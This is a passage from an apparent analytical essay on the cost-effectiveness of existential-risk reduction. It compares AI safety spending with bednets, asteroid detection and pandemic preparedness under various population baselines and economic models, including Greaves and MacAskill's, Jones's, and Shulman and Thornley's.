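The period of danger has to be short and the later risk very low. If V is fixed, the formula gives its highest value when r, the risk per century during the perils, equals 1 ÷ N, where N is the number of centuries they last. Greater danger therefore makes safety more valuable only until the risk reaches 50% per century if the perils last two centuries, or 2% if they last fifty.

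In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, written for Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán compares a wider range of futures by combining four paths for risk with five for value. The next table shows the value of a project that reduces extinction risk by one ten-thousandth of its level for five years. Value is measured in years of the world as it is today.

| Path of risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
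|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.34 | 180 |
| Time of perils | 0.009 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.007 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Falling exponentially | 0.0005 | 0.56 | 203 |

Logistic growth most closely matches a civilisation around one star. Under constant risk, it yields more value than the cubic growth of a civilisation spreading through space, because the value arrives sooner. Under a "time of perils", in which risk is high now and falls later, cubic growth yields more, but only by a factor of about six. That gap would be wider in a safer future. Muñoz Morán's worked example assumes a later risk of about 1% per century, which leaves little time for distant settlement, and stops after 120,000 years.

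A second perilous period lowers the value by only about a fifth, so the hypothesis does not have to be exactly right, as long as such periods are few and humanity has a good chance of surviving each one.

### What might end the perils

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none convincing. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes for more patience and unity between nations, but Thorstad sees little explanation of how these would reduce risk by a factor of thousands. Some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so even a world government would have at most twenty times as many people to protect as those countries do.

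Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument from economics. As people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. In his model, this can push risk towards zero. Thorstad replies that risk in the model comes from consumption, while most people who worry about extinction think it comes from new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, though each country would rather let others pay.

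The last reason, settlement of space, matters most here. If settlement ended the perils only by reaching other stars, a civilisation confined to one star would stay in danger. Thorstad thinks settlement would help mainly with natural disasters, a risk Ord puts at one in 10,000 per century, and would come too late to help with the other risks.

### Which threats distance stops

Humanity could protect itself from extinction by asteroid impact without leaving the solar system. Milan Ćirković's *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* cites a traditional estimate of about 10^-8 per year for an impact that would cause human extinction, which implies about 25 such impacts over 2.5 billion years. Self-sufficient settlements on several planets and in free-floating habitats would survive any one of them, so settling other stars would add almost no protection. The same is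 true of supervolcanoes.

A single supernova could affect every settlement around the Sun. JordanStone lists other dangers on this scale, such as extreme solar flares, wandering planets and failed attempts to modify a star. Confinement raises the risk of extinction most clearly in these cases. But Ord puts the risk from an exploding star at only about one in a billion per century, which adds up to about 2.5% over 2.5 billion years. A civilisation able to build a Dyson swarm might also detect the danger in advance and build shields.

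Travel time gives some protection against pandemics. The Mariner 7 probe took 128 days to reach Mars in 1969, long enough for many infections to become apparent on the way. Travel time would give less protection against people who deliberately carried a pathogen to every settlement, and Thorstad finds it hard to believe that anyone able to kill everybody on Earth could not also do this. Digital minds could not catch a biological disease, but malicious software traveling at the speed of light could reach them within minutes or hours anywhere in the solar system, so they would need to stay disconnected from one another to be safe.

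Distance protects settlements least against a hostile AI. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, Rendall quotes Ord's view that this risk is "almost completely correlated" between planets. Rendall thinks Ord overstates the correlation. An AI that spreads as information needs someone to receive it, and some settlers would probably cut off contact, perhaps because they had left Earth for religious reasons or to protect humanity from extinction. They might also have their own superintelligence to defend them. With enough settlements, the long-term future would remain large even if only a few survived.

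A commenter on Rendall's post objects that an AI could send killer probes. A probe is easier to send than a human colony, and today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. Rendall answers that a hostile AI would need strange motives to pursue a few hermits, and that defenders would see the attack coming.

The commenter has the better argument for a single solar system. An AI trying to capture all the Sun's energy would have reason to take apart the bodies the hermits lived on, even if it were indifferent to the hermits. Settlers around other stars would have more warning, but the AI could reach them with the same self-repairing machines that had carried them there. If such machines are impossible, nobody can escape to another star. Confinement therefore changes the risk from AI much less than the risk from supernovae.

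*Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* (Gottlieb, 2023) cites an estimate that building a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century. If a hostile AI comes before then, no settlement will be independent of Earth.

### War between settlements

Some writers think that settlement would make extinction more likely, even inside the solar system. In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that people should give up large-scale expansion into space. Technology for deflecting asteroids from Earth could also direct them towards it. According to Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?*, he expects space to be "extremely offense dominant", meaning that attacking would be much easier than defending.

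Deudney also thinks scattered populations would become alien to one another and might abandon restraints on dangerous technology. According to Bowen's review of the book, Deudney fears dictatorship too, because a space habitat needs strict control over its inhabitants.

Émile Torres concludes in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space*, published in Nautilus, that colonisation could raise the probability of human annihilation. Torres expects settlers to evolve into many species with different values, and argues that no government could keep the peace across interstellar distances, so each group would live in fear of the others.

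Ćirković replies that aggression is a product of biological evolution and that later minds need not inherit it. He also expects people to diversify on Earth whether or not they settle space. An attacker travelling between stars would use up enormous resources and face a well-prepared defender. It would gain little, since billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. Rendall similarly suggests that distant settlements would have little to fight about, just as the Amazon may have kept some South American countries at peace.

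These replies are weaker for one solar system than for interstellar space. Settlers confined to the Sun would have no undefended stars to use instead. Once the swarm was complete, a group could get more out of the Sun's energy only by using its share more efficiently or taking another group's. The distances are also short enough for an attack. Deudney concedes that the outer solar system is too far away for instant destruction by laser, but a delay of a few hours would not save a settlement that could not move or shield itself.

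Ćirković is more convincing about government. Messages between people around the Sun would take minutes or hours, a delay he calls trivial, so one authority could communicate with everyone. Gottlieb cites Kevin Kohler, who looked at the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires and concluded that a government can work if messages take up to about three months to arrive and an army takes up to about six.

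A radio signal reaches the inner Kuiper belt, beyond Neptune, in about seven hours. Today's spacecraft would take years to get there, but at 1% of the speed of light the journey would take about a month. By Kohler's standard, a mature civilisation could therefore govern the whole solar system, but not even the nearest other star, which is more than four years away by radio.

### More stars, more chances of disaster

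This limit strengthens JordanStone's case for delaying the first ships, because no government could stop a distant star system from starting a disaster that spreads through the galaxy. Such disasters include self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would expand at the speed of light and destroy all matter. JordanStone thinks that even if each system is very unlikely to start such a disaster, it is effectively certain that one eventually will.

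Dispersal thus has two opposite effects, which a simple calculation can combine. Suppose each star system has a probability q per century of a disaster that kills only its own inhabitants, and a probability p of starting one that kills everyone. If survivors resettle any lost system within a century, the risk of total extinction with n systems is roughly

**q^n + n × p**

Suppose that each century, every settled star has a 1% chance (q) of a disaster that kills everyone living around it, and a 10^-12 chance (p) of starting a disaster that kills everyone everywhere. A civilisation around one star then has an extinction risk of about 1% per century. With six stars, the risk falls to 7 × 10^-12, but with the 10^11 stars of the Milky Way, it rises to nearly 10%. These inputs are invented, but they show that a few independent settlements can provide almost all the protection dispersal can offer.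 If most disasters destroy only one planet or habitat, those settlements could all be around the Sun.

JordanStone's conclusion that a galactic disaster is inevitable depends on the risk staying above some fixed level. If the risk starts at 10% per century and halves every century, the chance of surviving forever is about 81%. A government or a technology that keeps improving safety could therefore prevent a disaster indefinitely.

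Ćirković doubts that anyone could destroy a galaxy. Pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take more energy than converting 3,000 Suns completely into energy would release. That is a good argument against the possibility of weapons that destroy everything at once, but it doesn't apply to replicators, which could attack one system at a time and build more weapons from what they found there.

### Could aligned AI make one system safe?

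JordanStone thinks that a government able to prevent galactic disasters would have to know every way of causing one, detect anyone doing so, and be strong enough to stop them. This probably requires a superintelligence. The task would be much easier around one star, where information arrives within hours and no group can leave, but it would still be very hard for any institution. An even chance of lasting 2.5 billion years requires the risk per century to be so low that a single century with a 10% risk would be as dangerous as more than three million centuries at the required level.

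Thorstad leaves AI out of his case against the time of perils, which Rendall considers an important gap. Bernard (2023), in *Charting the precipice*, examines the version in which the danger is ended by aligned AI, meaning AI that acts in line with human values. He lists 18 premises that the full argument may need. If they were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. He warns against taking this number literally, since many of the premises are probably correlated.

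Only five of Bernard's premises concern whether aligned AI could keep risk low. The AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks, stop hostile AI from emerging, stay aligned indefinitely, and remain out of the hands of bad actors, and there must be no unforeseen fatal danger. The probability that all five hold is 24% if each is 75% likely, and 3% if each is 50% likely. Staying around one star should make it somewhat easier to stop hostile AI and to keep the aligned AI from bad actors, because fewer places would be out of sight. It does little to keep the AI aligned, since an AI that slowly drifted away from human values would already control the whole system.

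Even these probabilities make a large difference to the value of AI safety. Suppose preventing a takeover leaves a civilisation with a lasting risk of 1% per century. It can then expect to survive about 100 more centuries. If aligned AI reduces the risk to one in a million per century, the civilisation can expect about a million centuries. Compared with the 100 centuries expected at 1% risk, a 24% chance of this reduction raises the average about 2,400-fold, to 240,000 centuries, and a 3% chance raises it about 300-fold.

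Almost all of this value comes from futures in which AI safety prevents a takeover, AI systems also guard against other dangers, and their successors remain trustworthy for as long as the civilisation lasts. Settling other stars could not replace this protection, because a hostile AI could follow the settlers. AI systems powerful enough to provide it could also enforce a permanent dictatorship, so making one solar system safe would not by itself make life there good.

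## What spending on AI safety buys under each baseline

Spending affects only one factor in the product formula, the change in the probability of catastrophe. Greaves and MacAskill estimate how much spending on AI safety could reduce that probability, then compare the result with spending on bednets, which protect sleeping children from malaria. The same calculation works for every baseline if their figures for the number of future lives are replaced with that baseline's.

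### From a billion dollars to a hundred

Greaves and MacAskill start from expert surveys that put the chance of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. To be cautious, they use only 0.1% for the coming century. They then guess that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. So $1 billion lowers the risk by 0.001 × 0.01 = 10^-5. A hundred dollars is a ten-millionth of that sum, which gives

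**10^-5 × 10^-7 = 10^-12 less risk per $100**

The last step assumes that a small donation achieves proportionally as much as a large one. Greaves and MacAskill think this is roughly right. Organisations that work on these risks accept donations of any size, and donors who fund the best projects first should get more from early dollars than from later ones.

Multiplying 10^-12 by the number of future lives gives the number of lives saved per $100. That is a trillion lives under their main estimate of 10^24 future lives, a million under a low estimate of 10^18, and 100 under a restricted estimate of 10^14, which excludes space settlement and digital minds.

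Bednets save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100, which Greaves and MacAskill treat as a rough upper limit on the good that money can do in the near future. GiveWell's estimates have stayed close to this figure. In 2020, it estimated a cost of $4,500 per life saved by nets in Guinea. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026) estimates that a $276 million grant for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo will avert 67,000 deaths, at about $4,100 each.

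### The same hundred dollars under four baselines

A future confined to one solar system could account for the whole main estimate of 10^24 expected lives. Newberry's printed figure for a solar system full of biological people is 10^27 lives, so a 0.1% chance of that future is enough. With the recalculated total of 5 × 10^26, the chance has to be 0.2%. If digital minds are possible and the total is 10^30, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

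The next table applies the 10^-12 reduction to each baseline, assuming that baseline's future happens if AI causes no catastrophe. Someone who gives the middle solar-system value only a 1% chance should divide its row by 100.

| Baseline | Future lives | Lives saved per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people | 8 × 10^9 | 0.008 | A third as many |
| Earth | 10^14 | 100 | 4,000 times |
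| Solar system, low | 2 × 10^19 | 2 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^8 times |
| Solar system, middle | 10^27 | 10^15 | 4 × 10^16 times |
| Solar system, high | 5 × 10^30 | 5 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^20 times |
| Cosmic, biological people | 2 × 10^50 | 2 × 10^38 | 8 × 10^39 times |
| Cosmic, digital minds | 10^54 | 10^42 | 4 × 10^43 times |

Excluding the rest of the cosmos divides the result by more than 10^23 but does not change which option is best. AI safety is still thousands of times better even if humanity never leaves Earth.

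These totals also assume that civilisation survives its later dangers. If people stay on Earth and face Thorstad's 20% risk in every century, surviving this one is worth only about 55 billion lives. AI safety would then save about 0.055 lives per $100, a little over twice as many as bednets. If people filled the solar system, it would still save far more lives than bednets, so whether people can leave Earth matters a lot when lasting risk is high.

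### The break-even population

AI safety matches bednets when the number of lives at stake, multiplied by 10^-12, equals 0.025. That happens at

**0.025 ÷ 10^-12 = 2.5 × 10^10, or 25 billion lives**

About eight billion people are alive now. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, expect more than ten billion births this century, which brings the total number of people to 18 billion. At the same rate, it would reach 25 billion around 2170. On these inputs, a donor who counts only people alive now or born in the next century and a half would still prefer AI safety.

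If only the present population counts, AI safety spending would save a life for $12,500, about three times what it costs with bednets. The true gap is probably somewhat wider, because bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. But a factor of three is small when the inputs are this rough. The gap would close if the risk were about 0.3% instead of 0.1%, or if $1 billion prevented 3% of catastrophes instead of 1%. The gap is mostly due to the low numbers Greaves and MacAskill chose.

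### Asteroids and pandemics

Greaves and MacAskill do the same calculation for two other risks, for which there is more evidence.

In 1996, NASA began the Spaceguard Survey, a search for asteroids that might hit Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and found over 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide. The most dangerous asteroids, those at least ten kilometres wide, hit Earth about once every 1.5 million centuries. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact would have a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and that advance warning would reduce this extinction risk by 5%. On these assumptions, the survey reduced extinction risk by about 5 × 10^-16 per $100 spent.

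The survey has left far fewer asteroids to find. The chance of an impact by a ten-kilometre asteroid in the next century is now about 1 in 150 million, and finding the remaining asteroids could cost another $1.2 billion.

For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill use the plan that Thorstad re-examined, in which spending $250 billion on health systems cuts the risk of an extinction-level pandemic by 1%. Published estimates of that risk over a century range from 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 50. Greaves and MacAskill exclude the method that gave the highest estimates, because the researchers who developed it thought it was flawed, and average the results of the other two methods to get 1 in 22,000.

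The last column of the table gives a new calculation of how many future lives each kind of spending needs in order to match bednets.

| Spending | Less risk per $100 | Lives saved, 10^18 to come | Lives saved, 10^14 to come | Break-even future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 10^-12 | 1 million | 100 | 2.5 × 10^10 |
| Past asteroid search | 5 × 10^-16 | 500 | 0.05 | 5 × 10^13 |
| Pandemic plan | 1.8 × 10^-16 | 200 | 0.02 | 1.4 × 10^14 |
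| Further asteroid search | 3 × 10^-19 | 0.3 | 0.00003 | 9 × 10^16 |

With 10^18 future lives, every row beats the 0.025 lives that bednets save. With only 10^14, further asteroid searches fall far below that figure and the pandemic plan falls just below it, while AI safety easily exceeds it. The low solar-system value of 2 × 10^19 is enough for all of them to beat bednets. So someone who assumes that people will never reach other stars can keep every risk on the list, but may have to drop some if they also assume that people will never live beyond Earth.

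The results close to the threshold depend heavily on the cost estimates. The past asteroid search passes at 10^14 only if it cost $71 million. Newberry (2021), in *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, puts the cost to date at around $600 million and gets $18,000 per life for an Earthbound future, which fails. The estimate for the pandemic plan errs toward too high a cost per life, because it uses a price at the extreme upper end of published costs for a plan that would improve health systems in general rather than target extinction. The blog post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* assumes that $25 billion could achieve the same 1% cut. If so, the cost per life on Earth falls from about $5,500 to $550, well below the cost per life saved with bednets.

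Estimates for further work on asteroids vary even more. Newberry gives just under $1,800 per life on the Earth baseline, assuming that every large impact would end humanity and that every detected asteroid is harmless. With Greaves and MacAskill's 1% and one-twentieth, the figure becomes $3.6 million. Greaves and colleagues also cite $400 per life for a $20 billion deflection system that the researcher Jason Matheny considered in 2007. That figure is no longer persuasive because Matheny put the risk of an extinction-level impact this century at one in a million, far higher than the later estimates.

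If each catastrophe would destroy the same future, the size of that future cancels out when the risks are compared with each other. AI safety comes out about 5,500 times as cost-effective as the pandemic plan whether 10^14 or 10^54 lives are at stake. The size does affect which risks are more cost-effective to reduce than buying bednets.

That ratio is the product of two factors. The first is 22, because Greaves and MacAskill's estimate of the risk from AI is 22 times their estimate of the risk from pandemics. The second is 250, which comes from assuming that $1 billion can remove 1% of AI risk, while removing 1% of pandemic risk costs $250 billion. Most of AI's lead therefore depends on a guess about how effective the spending is. If removing 1% of AI risk also cost $250 billion, AI safety would save 0.4 lives per $100 on the Earth baseline. That would still be 16 times as many as bednets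 save, down from 4,000 times.

The table leaves out another advantage of AI safety work, which is that it can matter even to people who think it is good to make lives better but not to create more of them. On their view, extinction deprives nobody of a future life, so an asteroid matters mainly for the people it kills. But a large population may exist after an AI takeover or under an entrenched dictatorship, and Greaves and MacAskill point out that improving its lives is good on almost any view. This advantage depends on the future population being large even when things go wrong.

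### What has changed since 2021

The working paper dates from 2021, and Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included a version in their book *Essays on Longtermism*. Some of the paper's evidence on AI is much older, including a survey from a 2008 conference.

Its 0.1% is low compared with newer survey estimates. In 2023, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The estimate depends heavily on who is asked. In the same paper, the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of 50.5% before the event began.

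The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel's forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of AI catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This threshold is lower than extinction, but it excludes a takeover in which most people survive. In the rapid case, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of catastrophes this deadly, from any cause, to AI, which is consistent with AI being the largest single risk.

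Forecasts of AI extinction vary widely around the median. The post *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* converts 163 forecasts from a 2022 tournament into annual risks, leaving out forecasts of exactly zero. Over the 78 years to 2100, the risk is about 1% for the median forecaster, 37% at the 95th percentile and one in a million at the 5th. With the original guess about effectiveness, even a one-in-a-million risk would make AI safety worth nearly 0.1 lives per $100 on the Earth baseline, about four times as many as bednets.

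It is harder to say what such forecasts measure. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven regrets taking part in the 2023 survey because it never specified how extinction would happen. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know what researchers think. She is right, but donors can't easily judge what share of the danger a project would remove if the forecast doesn't specify how extinction would happen.

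Spending has changed far more than the forecasts. Greaves and MacAskill call neglect "crucial" to their argument. When they wrote, Coefficient Giving was the only major foundation with AI risk as a key focus, and it spent under $30 million a year on it. It gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025 and may give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. The bulletin's figures for eleven funders total roughly $550 million in 2025 and $1.8 billion in 2026. These figures are best guesses and double-count some money that one funder gives through another. FAR.AI, a single research organisation, raised over $30 million in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026)).

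The next dollar should therefore achieve less than it did in 2021. If each doubling of total spending removes the same amount of risk, the effect of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the total, so it is 60 times smaller at $1.8 billion a year than at $30 million. On the Earth baseline, $100 would save 1.7 lives instead of 100, still nearly 70 times as many as if it were spent on bednets. On the present-people baseline, it would save about 1/200 as many as bednets would, if the risk stays at 0.1%.

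Funders have now spent more than the $1 billion that Greaves and MacAskill imagined, but nobody has shown whether this spending reduced the risk by 1%, or at all.

The calculation also doesn't determine how much anyone should spend in total. Greaves and Tarsney argue in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, which falls well short of supporting very large spending. Showing that the next $100 does more good in one place doesn't show that the next trillion dollars would. Coefficient Giving, the biggest funder of AI safety, funds both options. It raised its 2026 allocation to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, about what it may spend on AI safety, though it describes the increase as a one-off surge.

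### How wrong the guesses could be

The next table varies the risk and the effectiveness of spending. All its figures are new calculations of lives saved per $100. The comparable figure for bednets is 0.025.

| Assumptions | Present people | Earth | Solar system, low | Solar system, middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.008 | 100 | 2 × 10^7 | 10^15 |
| Risk ten times higher (1%) | 0.08 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^8 | 10^16 |
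| Risk ten times lower (0.01%) | 0.0008 | 10 | 2 × 10^6 | 10^14 |
| Spending 100 times less effective | 0.00008 | 1 | 2 × 10^5 | 10^13 |
| Spending 1,000 times less effective | 0.000008 | 0.1 | 20,000 | 10^12 |
| Risk ten times lower and spending 1,000 times less effective | 0.0000008 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 10^11 |

On the Earth baseline, AI safety spending still beats bednets after any one of these changes and loses only in the last row. But published guesses differ by more than these changes do. Tarsney's deliberately low estimate of the effect of a million dollars comes to 2 × 10^-18 per $100, half a million times lower than Greaves and MacAskill's. With that estimate, $100 of AI safety spending would save 0.0002 lives on the Earth baseline, and bednets would save more than 100 times as many. Under the low solar-system value, the same $100 of AI safety spending would save 40 lives.

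A donor who trusts the original inputs to within a factor of 4,000 can rely on the Earth baseline and ignore space altogether. The solar-system baseline helps the argument most when a donor thinks those inputs could be a million times too high, because its low value is large enough to cover an error of that size.

Spending $1 billion on bednets saves about 250,000 lives. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the same sum spent on AI safety would have to prevent 3% of catastrophes to match this on the present-people baseline, one in 400,000 on the Earth baseline, or one in 80 billion under the low solar-system value. No study could distinguish an effect of one in 80 billion from zero, though researchers could conceivably argue about whether a programme prevents 3% of catastrophes.

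Or from less than zero. Safety work might backfire, for instance by making AI systems more useful and so speeding up their deployment before anyone can control them. Let b be the chance that a project backfires, and let the harm be k times as large as the good it would otherwise do. The original result then has to be multiplied by

**(1 − b) − b × k**

If harm and good are equally large, a 40% chance of backfiring leaves a fifth of the expected benefit, or 20 lives per $100 on the Earth baseline, and a 49% chance leaves two lives. If the harm would be ten times as large as the good, a 10% chance of backfiring makes the expected effect negative. A larger future makes up for a small benefit but increases a loss, which in this case is 10 lives per $100 on the Earth baseline and 10^14 under the middle solar-system value.

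Greaves and MacAskill argue that it would be too pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is at least as likely to backfire as to succeed. That seems reasonable for the field as a whole, but much less so for any particular grant. They admit that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work.

The benefits of bednets are much easier to estimate and check than those of AI safety spending. GiveWell compared its predictions for earlier bednet campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo with survey data from 2023 and 2024, and found that malaria and child deaths had fallen by about as much as it had predicted. When it varied its assumptions for the new grant, the 75th percentile of results was only about four times the 25th. For AI safety, the comparable spread is a factor of thousands or more, and nobody can observe the catastrophes that a grant prevented.

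Greaves and MacAskill suggest that donors who can't tell which projects help could fund research into that question, or invest the money until a better opportunity appears. For AI, research is the better option, because a fund that waited until advanced AI was in wide use would have missed the chance to prevent a takeover. Greaves and colleagues give the period before that wide use as an example of when such a fund should pay out.

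## The case for AI safety that counts only people alive now or soon

Greaves and MacAskill's inputs imply that bednets save about three times as many present lives per dollar as AI safety. A donor who wants to save lives as cheaply as possible would choose bednets, but governments don't budget that way. The United States is willing to spend over 2,000 times as much to save one American life as it costs to save a life with bednets. By that standard, AI safety can be well worth its cost even if the distant future counts for nothing.

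### What people pay to avoid a small risk

American agencies usually estimate the dollar value of safety from wages. Shulman and Thornley explain the method in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job with an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of death. Ten thousand such workers would together receive an extra $10 million, and one additional death would be expected among them. That $10 million is called the value of a statistical life.

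The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) applies this figure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000), but the spending would protect perhaps 40 remaining years of life. Spread over two decades, the $100,000 comes to roughly 5% of GDP a year.

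Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3%. He argues that people have already made sacrifices on this scale for a smaller risk than many AI researchers expect from AI, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar result with a different model. Even if the risk is only about 1%, their ideal planner would pay at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But these figures are for eliminating a risk entirely, which nobody can offer. It is more useful to ask how much risk a given amount of money would remove.

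### How Jones turns risk into a budget

In Jones's model, people divide their income between consumption and safety for a number of years, after which AI either kills everyone or doesn't. If they spend X years' worth of GDP in total, then

**remaining risk = R × [(1 − φ) + φ × (1 − ξ)^X]**

Jones sets the risk if nobody spends anything (R) at 1%. He assumes that money could remove at most half of that risk (φ) and that one year's GDP would remove half of the removable share (ξ), so spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. He also assumes that the danger comes after ten years, and he gives no weight to future generations.

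People should keep spending on safety until another dollar of consumption is worth more to them than the safety that dollar would buy. The next table gives Jones's results when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
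| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more present-day population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with random inputs, including a risk between zero and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

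Spending falls to zero when the risk is very low or money does little to reduce it. In the baseline, a fivefold cut in either φ or ξ is enough to eliminate spending, as is a risk of 0.1% instead of 1%. The change is abrupt because the first dollar does the most good, so if it isn't worth spending, no later dollar is either.

Gilson (2026) reports Jones's summary that the right amount is at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

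### A problem with the ten years

Jones's percentages look too high on his own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of income per person and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones values a life ten years from now at about 120 years of consumption, after discounting. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is therefore worth about 0.4 years of consumption, a quarter of its cost. The programme would cost around $40 million for each life saved.

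The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model counts the safety bought by ten years of spending, but it sets only one year's lost consumption against the value of a life. A new calculation that charges for all ten years, and keeps everything else the same, gives these results:

| Risk without spending | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 2.4% | 0 (the break-even point) |
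| 3% | 2.7% |
| 5% | 8.3% |

With this change, the best amount to spend is zero in more than four-fifths of Jones's main simulations, and in about half of those where the risk can reach 10%. His conclusion that most scenarios justify spending 1% of GDP still holds if the risk is 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but not if it is 2% or less.

The result also depends heavily on Jones's guess that spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk by only a quarter of a percentage point. In slides from August 2025, Jones called spending $100 billion a year easy to justify. That comes to $1 trillion over ten years. If a life saved in ten years is worth $7.5 million, the spending has to reduce the risk to 340 million Americans by about 0.04 percentage points to break even. His baseline implies a reduction of only 0.01 points, but the spending might easily be four times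 as effective.

Some modelers assume that safety research greatly reduces the risk of catastrophe. In Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an AI company moves computing power from its customers to safety research. The customers lose about two months' worth of service during 18 months of rapid progress, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 25% to 14%. Gan presents this as a scenario, not a forecast.

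One commenter fears that spending $100 billion a year on AI safety could do more harm than good. Responding to *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about Jones's paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), the commenter notes that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Shulman and Thornley make a more modest proposal that is easier to check. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war to get a 17% risk over the next century, or about 1.85% over the next decade. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

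They propose a package of measures, such as better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Since at least five in nine people would die, each American's risk falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
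2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. Discounting by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The package passes the cost-benefit test even if only Americans alive today count, because they would receive about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion. Shulman and Thornley think a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. At that figure, the benefits are over 20 times the costs, using a 3% discount rate and the department's main value of $11.8 million per life.

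Most of the money is for pandemics, and AI safety and governance get at most $10 billion, so the success of the whole package is weak evidence about AI. On the same low values, though, $10 billion pays for itself if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. Greaves and MacAskill's guess implies a reduction of 0.01 points for that sum, more than six times what is needed.

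This argument is stronger than Jones's because it only has to show that a particular package is worth buying, not find the best budget for a whole economy. Its weak point is still the 0.1-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar but don't derive from evidence about the individual measures.

### Is extinction just eight billion deaths?

Both calculations treat the loss of everyone as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, uses asteroid defence to question whether people see it that way. She estimates that about $3 billion of American spending reduced the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 × 10^-5. That is around $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the value Jones uses.

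Chevalier's estimate includes a rough guess that the programme halved the danger. It also measures what a government did, which may not be what its citizens would want if they understood the risk. In a 2023 survey she cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. She suggests that people may find such low probabilities hard to judge, and that the risk from AI will be even harder to judge because nobody agrees on its probability.

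She also expects countries to leave the expense to others, since safety research paid for by one country protects them all. Shulman and Thornley's package avoids this problem, at least in theory, because its benefits to Americans alone exceed its cost. A $1 trillion programme with the same effect would cost more than it was worth to Americans, but it could still be worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

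AI could also harm people without killing them. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari lists mass unemployment and the concentration of power among the possible catastrophes. A calculation based on mortality would barely count a takeover that left everyone alive but powerless, even though people alive now would suffer from it. Lashkari also asks whether spending on safety can be separated from the pace of AI development, since many proposed safety measures also affect that pace.

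### Counting the next few generations

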